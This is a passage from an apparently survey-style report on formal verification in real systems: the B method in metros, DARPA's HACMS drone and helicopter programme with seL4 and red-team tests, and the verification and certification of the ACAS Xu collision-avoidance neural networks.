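Reuse made the investment worthwhile. A metro supplier sells much the same control system to many cities, so it can spread the cost of its models over many contracts. Siemens and Alstom both built product lines around their B models. Old proofs also have to work with new versions of the tools, so the makers of Atelier B kept the form, names and order of its proof obligations stable. KeYmaera X lacked this stability, and researchers had to redo their Autoware proofs for a new version.

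### How widely B is used

The most recent detailed count seems to be from Lecomte and colleagues (2020), who report that suppliers had used Atelier B for more than 100 automatic metro lines. Alstom's Urbalis 400, a radio-based train control system with software developed in B, equipped more than 100 metros and held about a quarter of the market for such systems. These figures come from the tool's vendor, and many of the trains still have drivers. But even a much lower number would make B far more widely deployed than any other method in this field.

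CLEARSY's *Extension of Line 14 of the Paris Metro* (2024) states that the control software originally developed with B still protects the line, which the city had just extended. Siemens Mobility (2025) announced in December that it had won the contract for new trackside automation on Line 8, where drivers will remain on board. RATP can no longer require B, so the contract is not evidence that B is still spreading.

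Outside railways, B has spread much less than its developers hoped. Smart card makers used it for a time because security standards required formal models. CLEARSY also worked with the chip manufacturer STMicroelectronics on a way to derive circuit designs from proved specifications. The circuits passed their tests, but nobody adopted the method. Engineers had to describe each circuit dozens of times at different levels of detail, one model went through 190 versions, and the work occupied CLEARSY's best people.

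## HACMS: DARPA's hack-resistant helicopter and its slow spread

DARPA's High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS), which ran from 2012 to 2017, used mathematical proof to keep hackers from taking over military vehicles. It ended with a helicopter that flew its course normally while hostile software ran on one of its computers. The methods held up in every published test, yet in 2025 DARPA began a new round of trials to find out what using them costs and how much expertise it takes.

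### The threat and the two aircraft

In 2011 the computer scientists Tadayoshi Kohno and Stefan Savage showed that they could take over a car without touching it. Fisher and colleagues, who managed HACMS for DARPA, describe one method Kohno and Savage used, a song that played perfectly on a PC but caused a buffer overflow in the car's CD player. In a buffer overflow, a program writes past the end of the memory reserved for some data, and attackers can use the excess data to insert their own instructions. HACMS targeted faults like this, which come from errors in the code rather than weak passwords or careless users.

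The programme assumed that the hardware was correct and that attackers knew everything about a vehicle, including its source code, but could not physically reach it. DARPA concentrated on remote attacks because one attacker could strike many vehicles at once. *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software* (Cofer, Gacek and colleagues) adds two assumptions for aircraft: an authorised operator may give any order, even one that destroys the aircraft, and attackers can always jam the radio or flood it with messages.

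Researchers worked on pairs of vehicles, one open to everybody and one restricted. The aircraft pair consisted of an open hobby quadcopter and Boeing's restricted Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter about ten metres long that can fly with or without pilots. The researchers developed their tools on the quadcopter, and Boeing's engineers then applied them to the Little Bird. This also tested whether engineers who had not invented the tools could use them.

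DARPA first hired a red team, a group of professional hackers, to test the original vehicles' defences by attacking them. The team had six weeks and access to all the documents and source code. They connected to the quadcopter in flight, told it to ignore its operator, crashed the operator's computer and flew the quadcopter themselves. They broke into the Little Bird in less than an hour. Klein, Andronick and colleagues say in *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* (2018) that the team could have crashed it or sent it anywhere.

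### How the protection works

The Little Bird has a flight computer, which keeps it in the air, and a mission computer, which talks to the ground station and runs the camera. Most of the protection is on the mission computer because messages from outside arrive there.

The mission computer runs seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system and the only part with full control of the machine. seL4's developers spent 11 person-years writing proofs for about 10,000 lines of code. seL4 divides the computer into partitions, and software in one partition can affect another only through channels that the designers have allowed. The kernel enforces this with records called capabilities. A program can use an object, such as an area of memory or a message channel, only if it holds a capability for that object, and the capability lists what the program may do with it.

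Klein and colleagues describe four main results about seL4:

- Functional correctness: the kernel's code does only what its specification allows.
- Authority confinement: no component ever gains more authority than the access policy gives it.
- Integrity: no component can change data that the policy does not let it change.
- Confidentiality: no component can learn about another without permission. The proof does not cover timing channels, in which a program infers secrets from how long something takes.

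These results let designers reason about a whole aircraft from a diagram of its components. Suppose they want only authenticated commands to reach the flight computer. On the quadcopter, one driver program handles the connection to that computer, and only the cryptography component has a channel to the driver. That component forwards only commands with valid authentication. seL4 rules out any other route, so the designers need to trust the cryptography component and the driver's isolation, but not the camera software, which runs on Linux in a separate partition. If hackers seize that whole partition, they can send false pictures and messages through its one channel, but they cannot reach the cryptographic keys or the flight computer.

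The kernel cannot protect a component from faults in its own code, so the researchers rewrote critical components in Ivory, a language that the software company Galois created for the purpose. Ivory compiles to C, the usual language for embedded devices, but leaves out the features of C that most often cause memory errors. For example, arrays have a fixed length, and programmers cannot calculate memory addresses themselves. A program that passes Ivory's checks is therefore safe from buffer overflows, but it may still contain logic errors that steer the aircraft in the wrong direction.

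The third element is a model of the architecture, written in the design language AADL. It shows the hardware, the software components and the connections between them. A tool called AGREE attaches a contract to each component, stating what it assumes about its inputs and what it guarantees about its outputs. Suppose a filter passes messages to a component that plans the route. Write A₁ and G₁ for the filter's assumption and guarantee, A₂ and G₂ for the planner's, and A and G for those of the two together. Apart from checking that A implies A₁, AGREE has to show that

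G₁ implies A₂, and A, G₁ and G₂ together imply G.

If the filter guarantees that it passes only well-formed messages and the planner assumes no more than that, the first condition holds. AGREE uses SMT solvers for these checks and can repeat them at every level of a large design without analyzing the components' internals. Boeing's aircraft can take commands from several ground stations with different levels of authority, and the team used AGREE to verify that it follows only the commands each station is authorized to give.

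AGREE assumes that the lowest-level components meet their contracts. Engineers have to establish this by other means, and Cofer and colleagues list testing as one option. A system-wide AGREE proof can therefore rest partly on tests.

Finally, a tool called Trusted Build generated the configuration and connecting code from the AADL model so that the finished software would match the design, but most of the tool was unverified.

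### Cyber-retrofit

Few customers can afford to replace all the software in an aircraft. The HACMS teams instead strengthened the existing system in stages. Fisher and colleagues call this a cyber-retrofit and compare it to making an old building resistant to earthquakes.

Klein and colleagues describe the stages of securing the Little Bird's mission computer, whose original software ran to 87,000 lines. Boeing's engineers first moved all of it, unchanged, into a single partition on seL4. This added no security, because a hacker who got in still had access to everything, but it made the next stage possible. They then split the software into several partitions with narrow channels between them. Next they rewrote the most important parts, including communications and cryptography, to run directly on seL4 without Linux. They left the camera software as it was, in its own partition. Finally,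 they assessed the security of the whole system from its architecture and the quality of each part.

### The red team's attacks

HACMS had three 18-month phases, and the red team attacked the modified vehicles at the end of each. The team again had the source code and, according to Fisher in *DARPA's HACMS Program*, also took part in design meetings.

| Phase | Main changes | Attack | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
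| 1 | Much of the quadcopter's software rewritten in Ivory; Little Bird's mission software moved onto seL4 | Six weeks of attempts to disrupt the quadcopter by radio | No way in |
| 2 | seL4 partitions on both aircraft, with camera software left in Linux | Remote attacks, then attacks from inside the Linux partition | Camera software lost, flight unaffected |
| 3 | Part of Little Bird's flight-control software rewritten; a monitor added to keep it inside a set area | Infected USB device and malicious camera software | Aircraft stayed under control and in its area |

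The most informative attack began inside the Linux partition, where DARPA gave the red team root access so they could run any code they liked. They destroyed the quadcopter's camera software in flight but could not get out of the partition or disturb anything needed for flying. They failed in the same way on the Little Bird. The safety pilot noticed no difference in how the helicopter handled with the new software.

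It is harder to establish how much of the improvement came from proof. The original quadcopter had no security and sent its messages unencrypted, so ordinary encryption would have stopped some of the first attacks. The root-access test avoids this problem because the hackers were already past any outer defences, and only the isolation between partitions, which seL4's developers had proved, could contain them.

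In its final report, quoted by Cofer and colleagues, the red team called the vehicles resilient to "most forms of attack", to a degree rarely seen even in fielded systems. It found no memory corruption or breach of isolation in the formally verified components. DARPA goes further in *HACMS*, saying that the system has never been hacked, including in a challenge at the hacking conference DEF CON. This is good evidence, but a prototype faces far fewer attackers than a weapon in service, and they have less to gain.

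### What HACMS proved

Fisher and colleagues list three system-wide properties that the team proved for the quadcopter: its software is memory safe, it drops any message that is malformed or unauthenticated, and any valid message that reaches it will eventually affect the motor controller. The last property does not guarantee that a message will arrive, because an attacker can jam the radio.

These properties concern memory and messages inside the computers, not whether the aircraft flies well or avoids a hillside, so the team did not need to model wind, terrain or other aircraft. The closest it came to a safety property was with the monitor that keeps the Little Bird inside a set area. Fisher and colleagues report that the team proved the monitor's software functionally correct, but the aircraft stays inside the area only if the monitor receives the correct position and the helicopter responds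 as expected. HACMS avoided much of the difficulty of proofs about driverless cars by choosing properties that do not depend on the outside world.

The proofs also had gaps inside the computers. Klein and colleagues say the argument from the kernel's theorems to the security of the whole aircraft remained informal. Their proof about the program that sets up the partitions covered a model of that program but not yet its code. They assumed the cryptography was sound, and an attacker who stole an operator's credentials could give orders as the operator. The Little Bird's flight computer kept VxWorks, an unverified commercial operating system, because of the computer's hardware. The team accepted this because the mission computer stood between VxWorks and the outside world.

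DARPA's own summaries tend to obscure these limits. In them, DARPA says researchers rewrote about 80,000 of the quadcopter's 100,000 lines of code "with formal methods", which could suggest that all 80,000 were proved to behave correctly. Much of that code was in Ivory, which guarantees much less. Klein and colleagues, who built seL4, caution that the teams did not base all of the vehicles' software on mathematical models and reasoning, because formal verification was not yet ready for that scale.

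### From flight tests to reports

During the third phase, HACMS researchers carried out transition studies with military programmes, including those for small ground robots, kits that make army trucks drive themselves, control systems on ships, networked weapons and satellites. Every study produced a report on which HACMS technologies might help, and some also included a trial on part of the system, often with the programme's own engineers. DARPA now says it "successfully applied" the tools to satellites and self-driving convoy trucks, which probably refers at least partly to these studies. Neither account mentions the resulting software going into service.

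Fisher and colleagues hoped the military would start requiring proofs in its contracts. Companies would then have to learn the methods to win work, and could reuse them in civilian products such as insulin pumps. Congress responded with a clause in the defence authorisation act of 2018, quoted by Fisher, that told the Defense Department to study methods and tools "such as the HACMS program" but did not require anyone to use them.

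DARPA meanwhile funded work to make the tools easier to use. In its Cyber Assured Systems Engineering (CASE) programme, a team that included several HACMS researchers built a toolset called BriefCASE. It checks an engineer's AADL model for weaknesses and suggests security requirements. The engineer can then choose standard changes, such as a filter that blocks malformed messages or a partition around old software. BriefCASE inserts them into the design, generates much of the code and updates the assurance case, a structured argument with evidence, as the design changes. For filters and monitors, it also produces a proof that the compiled program matches its contract.

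*Cyber Assured Systems Engineering at Scale* (Cofer, Amundson and colleagues, 2022) describes a trial on the cockpit electronics of the CH-47F, an army transport helicopter. Collins Aerospace, which makes the electronics, wanted to connect tablet computers to the aircraft without giving hackers a way in. Most of the people who did the work were product engineers with no experience of formal methods, and they finished on time and within budget. This is better evidence than the Little Bird that product engineers can use formal methods, although the research team helped them write the specifications.

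The trial took place in a laboratory and had limits typical of a first use. The monitors needed more processing time than the engineers had expected, the documentation was poor, and the engineers had to write some of the networking code by hand. Nobody had updated the seL4 proofs for the processor in the helicopter's equipment, so the kernel in the demonstration was not fully verified. The team expected the differences to be minor, but a proof covers only particular versions of hardware and software and may no longer apply when a product changes.

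A later programme, PROVERS (Pipelined Reasoning of Verifiers Enabling Robust Systems), deals with this directly. Its tools are supposed to guide ordinary engineers towards designs that are easy to prove and reduce the work of repairing proofs when software changes. DARPA's *Revolutionizing Cyber Resiliency for Military Systems* (2025) presents PROVERS as a response to the steep learning curve of formal methods. The paper also describes the available tools as less polished than ordinary ones and needing more investment at the start.

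### Capstone and Accelerator

In June 2025 DARPA announced that the US Air Force would try its tools on the MQ-9 Reaper, a remotely piloted aircraft already in service. This was the first project of the Resilient Software Systems Capstone, in which DARPA and the armed services share the cost of trials on operational platforms. Each project lasts about 24 months. DARPA's *Accelerating cyber resilience* (2025) says that the Air Force chose the Reaper because both the aircraft and the organisation around it had lower barriers than others, so a good result there might not carry over to a more difficult programme.

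The Reaper project also differs from HACMS in method. Fisher and colleagues learned from HACMS not to verify existing code, because it is easier to write a program and its proof together. The Reaper tools are designed for existing code, from which they generate models of its behaviour. The Air Force wants them partly to save time, since testing a software upgrade on an older weapon can take 12 to 18 months. If engineers find faults while writing the software, they may need less testing at the end.

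The Accelerator is a smaller programme that pays makers of formal methods tools to work with defence contractors for 18 months. A government red team attacks the contractor's system, the partners apply their tools, and the red team attacks again. DARPA (2025), in answers to prospective bidders, refused to accept a company's own red-team results in place of the government's. It also said the first assessment would use ordinary commercial tools alongside the formal ones, to measure what formal methods add to current good practice, a comparison HACMS never made. Bidders may propose fitting seL4 into a contractor's system to see what this costs and how well it performs.

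DARPA expected the Accelerator to start in December 2025, with the first red-team attacks around March 2026, but called these dates conceptual. On that timetable the projects would end in mid-2027. The Reaper project would finish at about the same time if it started when DARPA announced it. *Provable Security* (Shull, 2026), a Pentagon presentation from May, lists the Capstones as running from 2025 to 2028 and still collecting data. DARPA does not appear to have published results from any of them by December 2026.

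The Army has its own Capstone plans and is considering a line of acquisitions instead of a single vehicle. In 2024, it tested DARPA's tools on the MRZR, a light off-road vehicle. Mills, Kapadia and Price (2025) say in *CORRECT BY CONSTRUCTION FOR LSCOA* that hackers who got into the vehicle could not make it do anything its operator had not approved.

### Have the tools "already transitioned"?

DARPA says on its *Resilient Software Systems Capstone* page that many of its tools have "already transitioned" to the armed services "for further development and operational deployment". It also says that the Capstone projects will assess how much resilience the tools provide and what cost, time and expertise it takes to adopt them. This suggests that the tools that have "transitioned" may not yet be in routine use.

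A transition only hands a tool over to another organisation, and "for further development" implies that at least some of these tools were not ready for use. These transitions count as partial adoption, the third rung on the ladder of outcomes. The HACMS aircraft and the CH-47F trial are demonstrations, the second rung. The Reaper is in service, but its new software is also part of a demonstration, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *DARPA Calls on Industry to Assist With Improving, Strengthening DoD Cybersecurity* (2025). The 2018 act set no standard, so it does not put HACMS on the fourth rung.

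Shull makes a larger claim of "over 20 successful transitions" to military acquisition programmes, but does not name them or say how far each one went. He also cites a 2025 assessment in which the Pentagon's acquisition office found that one product built with formal methods had benefits for cost, quality and schedule, but he doesn't identify the product or give figures. There may be good reasons for leaving out these details, since a military service has little incentive to tell its enemies which software protects which weapon. Some of the 20 could be in routine use despite the lack of a public example.

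The most telling assessment comes from an article by Mills, the Army's adviser to DARPA's director, and two co-authors who also work with the agency. The article urges the Army to adopt formal methods, yet it describes the successes of the past decade as "disparate, small-scale and largely unharnessed by the services". Mills and the co-authors want to promote the technology, so they are unlikely to have understated its use. DARPA's statement is therefore probably true of individual tools, but it is not evidence that verified software is common in American weapons, or that any HACMS vehicle led to a fielded one.

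seL4 has done better. By 2018, according to Klein and colleagues, companies were using it in aerospace, autonomous aviation and connected devices. HACMS can take only part of the credit, because seL4 already existed and its existence was one of the reasons DARPA thought the programme could succeed.

### What still holds it back

Shull lists four obstacles: too few trained people, a belief that formal methods are prohibitively slow and expensive, difficulty fitting the tools into normal development, and no policy that rewards their use. He calls the belief about cost a misconception. He may be right, but the Pentagon is still gathering the data that would show this. AI may ease the shortage of experts. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that the company's AI model proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries.

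The Pentagon's answer is to let programmes start with lighter verification, and Shull sets out a draft scale of five levels. At the first, a contractor supplies an automatically extracted description of the system's architecture. At the second, it describes the valid inputs at every interface, and at the third it certifies that the software is memory safe. Only the top two levels require proofs of specific properties or of full functional correctness. Shull thinks many programmes could benefit from the lighter levels, and each level produces something that a contract can specify. The lighter levels give a weaker guarantee, however, since seL4's isolation depends on the kind of proof required at the top of the scale.

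Congress has also become more specific. For the 2026 defence budget, the Senate Armed Services Committee told the department to write a strategy for moving DARPA's formal methods research into production. Shull's presentation was part of that work. It ended with questions for the audience, including how the government should describe such a security upgrade in its requirements, monitor progress and know whether the work had succeeded.

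## ACAS Xu: aircraft collision avoidance and the verification of neural networks

ACAS Xu is a collision avoidance system for drones that tracks nearby aircraft and advises the drone when to turn. In 2016, some of its developers and researchers at Stanford proposed replacing its huge table of advice with a neural network. The aviation standard for ACAS Xu kept the table, but a later version of their design became the standard test case for the formal verification of learned components, the parts of a system whose behaviour comes from training rather than written rules. Researchers have proved many statements about these networks but have also found that they can steer a drone into a collision.

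### From a table to 45 networks

Large airliners carry TCAS, which tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has sponsored a successor, ACAS X, with one version for airliners (ACAS Xa) and another for drones (ACAS Xu). ACAS Xu can give both vertical and horizontal advice, but the neural networks cover only the horizontal advice.

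Every second, the horizontal part chooses one of five advisories. "Clear of conflict" means that the drone need not turn. The other four are weak and strong turns to the left and right, at 1.5 and 3 degrees per second. The choice depends on seven quantities:

- the distance to the other aircraft, called the intruder
- the direction in which the intruder lies
- the intruder's heading relative to the drone's
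- the drone's speed
- the intruder's speed
- the time until the two aircraft lose their vertical separation
- the previous advisory

Julian, Lopez and colleagues explain in *Policy Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* that the developers modelled an encounter as a series of decisions with uncertain outcomes, instead of writing rules for choosing an advisory. The developers then used dynamic programming, which works backwards from later states to earlier ones, to score every advisory in every state. In flight, the system looks up the scores for the nearest state in the table and picks the best advisory. Because sensors are imperfect, it weighs the scores of several states the aircraft might be in.

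The full table took up hundreds of gigabytes. The developers made it 180 times smaller by removing entries where the scores changed smoothly. That left 120 million states with five scores each, or 600 million numbers. These still needed over 2 gigabytes, which is a lot for certified aircraft electronics.

Julian and colleagues trained a neural network to reproduce the table. The network had about 600,000 parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and needed about a thousandth of the memory. Their first training method matched the scores closely but reproduced the table's turn advisories only 72–74% of the time, because the two best scores are often nearly equal and a small error can change which advisory comes first. Penalising such errors more heavily raised the figure to 90–94%. In 1.5 million simulated encounters, the estimated chance of a near mid-air collision was about 1.5 in 10,000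 with the table and 1.3 in 10,000 with the network, probably because the network smoothed out the table's jagged edges. Julian and colleagues warned, however, that neural networks raised "significant certification concerns".

To get answers faster, the developers later replaced the single network with 45 smaller ones, one for each combination of the five possible previous advisories and nine values of the time until vertical separation is lost. Each network takes the other five quantities as inputs and has six hidden layers of 50 units. Together the networks need less than 3 megabytes. Kuper, Katz and colleagues (2018) note in *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* that the developers split the network because of hardware constraints, but that the split also made verification easier.

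### How Reluplex works

Simulations test only some combinations of distances, angles and speeds, but a network gives advice for every possible combination, so simulations cannot rule out bad advice between the tested cases. Before 2017, the tools that could rule it out handled only networks with about 10 to 20 hidden units. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) presented Reluplex, an SMT solver that could handle the 300 hidden units in an ACAS Xu network.

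Each hidden unit multiplies the values from the previous layer by weights, sums them, and adds a constant. It then applies the function ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The solver searches for a counterexample, an input that meets a property's conditions but produces a forbidden output.

Without the ReLUs, this would be a set of linear equations and inequalities, which the simplex method, a standard algorithm, solves quickly. A ReLU is not linear, but it consists of two linear pieces. The unit is either active (z ≥ 0, with output z) or inactive (z ≤ 0, with output 0). Choosing one piece for every unit gives an ordinary linear problem, but the number of possible combinations doubles with each unit. With 300 units there are 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, which is too many for any computer to try. Katz and colleagues also proved that the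 problem is NP-complete, so probably no method is fast in every case.

Reluplex avoids most of these combinations by putting off the choice:

1. It gives each unit two variables, b for the value before the ReLU and f for the value after it. At first it does not insist that f = max(0, b).
2. It uses the simplex method to find values that satisfy all the linear constraints.
3. If f ≠ max(0, b) for some unit, it changes one of the two values to repair the unit, then restores any linear constraints that this has broken.
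4. If it has had to repair the same unit five times, it splits the problem into two cases, one with the unit active and one with it inactive.
5. Throughout, it calculates the range of values that each variable can take. If b cannot be negative, the unit must be active and needs no split.

The search ends when all the constraints hold, which gives a counterexample, or when every case leads to a contradiction, which gives a proof.

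Katz and colleagues illustrate the method with a network small enough to work through by hand. It has one input x, two hidden units and one output y:

b₁ = x, b₂ = −x, f₁ = max(0, b₁), f₂ = max(0, b₂), y = f₁ + f₂.

Suppose we want to know whether any x between 0 and 1 makes y at least 0.5. Reluplex starts with every variable at 0. Since y is too small, it sets y to 0.5, and then sets f₁ to 0.5 so that the sum is right. Now f₁ is 0.5 but b₁ is 0, which violates the first ReLU, so Reluplex raises b₁ to 0.5. This forces x to be 0.5 and b₂ to be −0.5. The second ReLU already holds, because max(0, −0.5) is 0. Reluplex has found x = 0.5 without splitting.

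A proof may require splitting a unit into its active and inactive cases. Suppose we want to show that y never exceeds 1 when x is between −1 and 1. The ranges alone are not enough, because f₁ and f₂ can each be as large as 1, which would allow y to reach 2. Reluplex therefore splits on the first unit. If it is active, x is at least 0, so b₂ is at most 0 and f₂ is 0. Then y equals x, which is at most 1. If the first unit is inactive, f₁ is 0 and y equals f₂, which is also at most 1, so the property holds. Trying every combination would have taken four cases, but two were enough here because, in each, the ranges determined whether the second unit was active. On the ACAS Xu networks, Katz and colleagues found that splitting on about 10% of the units was often enough for the ranges to determine the rest.

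### The ten properties

Katz and colleagues tested ten properties, some on most of the 45 networks and others on only one. The times below are totals for all the networks tested, excluding those on which the solver timed out.

| Property | Networks | Result | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. If the intruder is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold (low scores are better) | 45 | Proved for 41, timed out on 4 | 110 |
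| 2. In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | Proved for 1, false for 35 | 23 |
| 3 and 4. If the intruder is directly ahead, the advice is never "clear of conflict" | 42 each | Proved for all | 8 and 3.5 |
| 5, 6, 9 and 10. The advice is consistent within a given region, such as "strong right" for a nearby intruder approaching from the left | 1 each | Proved | 5 to 50 each |
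| 7. With large vertical separation, the advice is never a strong turn | 1 | Timed out | – |
| 8. With large vertical separation and "weak left" as the previous advisory, the advice is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | False | 11 |

Of the 171 checks, 130 ended in a proof, 36 in a counterexample and five in a timeout. The completed checks took about ten days of computing. Reluplex was a large advance over general-purpose solvers. On eight simpler questions, it answered all eight in under two minutes each, while the best of five general-purpose solvers answered three, with four hours allowed for each.

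The two property violations had different causes. For property 8, the network's output differed from the table, and the developers planned to retrain it. For property 2, the researchers decided that the networks' behaviour was acceptable after all and that the mistake was in the specification. The networks are strongly biased toward repeating the previous advisory, so after a turn they may give "clear of conflict" the worst score even when the intruder is far away.

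Rounding errors could also, in principle, make the proofs wrong, because Reluplex uses floating-point arithmetic for speed. Katz and colleagues monitored the errors and corrected them when they grew too large, but acknowledged that this did not guarantee a sound result.

### Collisions in the closed loop

All ten are open-loop properties, which concern only the network's output at one instant. Katz and colleagues recognised that somebody would still have to verify that following the network's advice avoids collisions.

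Manzanas Lopez, Johnson and colleagues made a start in *Neural Network Verification Methods for Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Properties*. They analyzed ten encounters, including a head-on approach and a tail chase, and for each calculated all the positions the aircraft could reach from a small set of starting points. The drone stayed safe in all ten, but the starting points covered only a tiny part of the conditions in which the system is supposed to work.

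Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, tried to cover all of them. Their assumptions favoured the system: both aircraft keep a constant speed, the intruder flies straight, the sensors are perfect, and the drone follows every advisory exactly and immediately. The drone could fly at 100 to 1,200 feet per second and the intruder at up to 1,200. Each encounter began with the aircraft more than 60,760 feet (18.5 kilometres) apart and counted as a collision if they came within 500 feet horizontally at the same altitude.

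They combined two techniques. The first, quantisation, rounds the aircraft's positions, speeds and headings to a grid before passing them to the network. This leaves finitely many possible inputs, so one can run the network on each and record the output, however large or complicated the network is. The quantised network behaves like a large table again, but the aircraft doesn't have to store the table.

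The other technique is backward reachability, which starts from collisions and looks for encounters that could lead to them:

1. Divide all possible collisions into cells, according to the aircraft's relative position, speeds, heading and previous advisory. The first attempt used 1,267,200 cells.
2. For each cell, calculate where the aircraft must have been one second earlier, given the advisory that the drone was following.
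3. Run the network on the grid points in that earlier region, and discard those where it would have given different advice.
4. Repeat from the remaining states. If none are left, no encounter leads to this cell. If the aircraft are now more than 60,760 feet apart, there is an encounter in which the quantised system causes or fails to prevent a collision.

Bak and Tran then replayed any such encounter on the original networks, without rounding. If the original system avoided the collision, they made the grid finer and tried again. They proved that this process eventually either finds a collision in the original system or shows that the quantised one is safe.

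It usually found a collision in under a minute, and aircraft controlled by the original networks collided too. In one encounter, a fast intruder came into range of a slow drone, and the aircraft collided even though the network commanded a turn immediately. Another encounter was more worrying because the network turned the drone back into the path of an intruder coming up from behind when the drone was already moving clear.

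Many of the collisions involved a slow drone and a fast intruder, so Bak and Tran looked for a safe range of speeds. They proved the quantised system safe when the drone flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, checking 3.7 million cases in about 32 minutes. At 950 to 1,000 feet per second, they found another collision in the original system. Since 1,000 feet per second is about 1,100 kilometres per hour, faster than an airliner cruises, the proof is of little use for most drones. Limiting the intruder's speed did not help much either. They found a collision with an intruder flying at only 390 feet per second, possibly because the angle to the intruder jumped from −180 to 180 degrees as it passed behind the drone, which abruptly changed the network's input.

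The collisions are stronger evidence because they occur even with perfect sensors and an intruder that flies straight, and there is no reason to expect the networks to do better in real conditions. The same assumptions weaken the safety proof, which holds only under those conditions and only for the quantised system. The proof also checks for collisions just once a second, and two aircraft approaching head-on at these speeds can pass through the 500-foot zone between checks. Bak and Tran say that known methods could close this last gap.

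Collisions were rare in simulation, even though the networks were found "unsafe." Bak and Tran simulated random encounters and found about 17 collisions in every 1.5 million when the aircraft started at the same altitude, and fewer than one in ten million when they started at different altitudes. Their result also covers only an early prototype of the networks, not the table or the vertical advice in the full system.

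These collisions do not contradict the ten properties. Property 3 guarantees that the network advises a turn when an intruder is directly ahead and approaching. It does not guarantee that the turn goes the right way, that it comes soon enough, or that the next advisory won't reverse it. In the encounter with the fast intruder, the network advised a turn and the aircraft still collided. Proving more properties of the same kind would not necessarily help, because safety depends on a long sequence of advisories and on how far the aircraft move between them.

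### What the standard adopted

The standard for ACAS Xu adopted lookup tables. A committee of RTCA, which writes American standards for aviation equipment, and RTCA's European counterpart, EUROCAE, approved the standard on 9 September 2020 as DO-386 in the United States and ED-275 in Europe (RTCA, 2020). The RTCA minutes describe corrections to the way the software looks up values in its tables and do not mention neural networks. French researchers who wanted to use networks also treated the tables as part of the standard.

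The committee knew about the networks. Jessica Lopez and Michael Owen, who helped write the original paper on compressing the table, both worked on the standard. Neal Suchy of the FAA, whom Julian and Katz both thank in their papers, seconded the motion to approve it. The minutes record no reason for leaving the networks out, but the most likely one is that aviation had no accepted way to certify a learned component.

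The committee relied on simulation instead of proof. Each chart in one presentation summarised 300 million simulated encounters. In another set of tests, engineers used 23 classes of difficult encounters to look for weaknesses. ACAS Xu could not resolve every encounter in a simulation of the crowded airspace around Los Angeles, but it did better than the systems the engineers compared it with.

This approach evaluates whether the system reduces the risk of collision, not whether it makes collisions impossible. That is partly unavoidable, since no system can protect a drone from a faster aircraft whose pilot is trying to hit it. But an average can hide dangerous cases like Bak and Tran's tail chase, because a system that prevents many more collisions than it causes can still steer an aircraft that was out of danger into another's path.

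### DAIDALUS and the proofs about ACAS X

The comparison included DAIDALUS, detect-and-avoid software from NASA's Langley Research Center. It predicts whether a drone will come too close to other aircraft and shows the remote pilot which headings, speeds and altitudes to avoid. NASA's researchers proved its core algorithms correct in PVS, a proof assistant descended from the prover SRI used on SIFT. RTCA then included DAIDALUS in DO-365, its standard for detect-and-avoid equipment on drones, as a reference implementation that manufacturers can use or compare with their own software. Its verified design has therefore reached the fourth rung of the ladder of outcomes, which the ACAS Xu networks have not reached.

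DAIDALUS was much easier to verify than a neural network because its algorithms are explicit geometric formulas. They extend each aircraft's current course in a straight line and calculate whether the aircraft will come too close to each other within a set time. A researcher can define the right answer and prove that the formula gives it for all positions and speeds. The proofs do not show that the other aircraft will keep to its course or that the remote pilot will react in time. They also cover only the algorithms, not the released code, which NASA tested against the formal definitions.

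RTCA's committee compared the two systems in the same simulations. DAIDALUS did better at preventing the two mildest of four grades of dangerous approach, partly because it warns earlier, while ACAS Xu did better at preventing the two most serious. Both met all the safety guidelines. The proofs gave DAIDALUS no visible advantage in this comparison, which measured how well each system's advice worked, not whether the software calculated it correctly.

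In 2015 work cited by Katz and colleagues, Jean-Baptiste Jeannin, André Platzer and others studied ACAS X itself, modelling both the aircraft's continuous motion and the system's discrete decisions. They proved, under stated assumptions, when an advisory to climb or descend is safe, and compared the result with the advice in the table. In some cases, the version of ACAS X they examined gave advice that conflicted with their theorem.

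This shows that closed-loop proof can find weak points in a real design, but not that the developers changed the design because of it. RTCA's minutes cover each late change to ACAS Xu. The changes came from reviewers' comments, tests, simulations and a hazard analysis, and the minutes do not link any of them to a proof. Ryan Gardner, one of Jeannin's co-authors, spoke at the meeting but presented simulation results. This evidence is limited because the proofs concerned vertical advice and the developers could have used them earlier.

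### Networks with a table as backup

The table's size remained a problem. *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* (Damour et al., 2021), by researchers in France, proposed a hybrid meant to use the networks without giving up the table's approved behaviour. The drone would normally use the networks, but it would switch to a stored piece of the table wherever the two might disagree.

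To find these places, the researchers divided the possible inputs into boxes whose corners are entries in the table. A network passes in a box if every advisory it can give there matches one the table gives at a corner. They checked each box in advance with Reluplex and other tools. A simple program on the drone would then work out which box the drone was in and use the network if it had passed there and the table otherwise.

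Pagetti (2023) reports in *CertifAI* that there were 304,000 boxes when both aircraft's speeds were fixed. The networks that Katz and colleagues had studied passed in 84% of them, and the check took five days. Networks trained to resist small changes in their inputs passed in 94%, and the check took 17 hours. When the speeds could vary, there were more than 36 million boxes. Checking the original networks would have taken over a year, but checking one specially trained set took three days, and it passed in 93%.

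The remaining 7% amounts to about 2.5 million boxes. Damour and colleagues stored each box as two opposite corners. Stored this way, the list would take up about 100 megabytes, not counting the pieces of the table. This is far more than the networks need but much less than the full table.

The hybrid's specification is better than the ten properties because the table defines the correct output everywhere. Damour and colleagues argued that the ten properties had no explicit link to the aviation standard and were not enough for certification. But a proof that the networks match the table does not show that the table prevents collisions, so the hybrid's safety would still depend on the simulations behind DO-386.

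Certification also requires an argument that regulators will accept. Gabreau, Gauffriau and colleagues set one out for ACAS Xu in *Toward the certification of safety-related systems using ML techniques* (2022), but they had to base it on an unpublished draft of a standard for machine learning in aviation. They warned that parts of the argument might have to change when the final version appeared.

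### Contests and commercial tools

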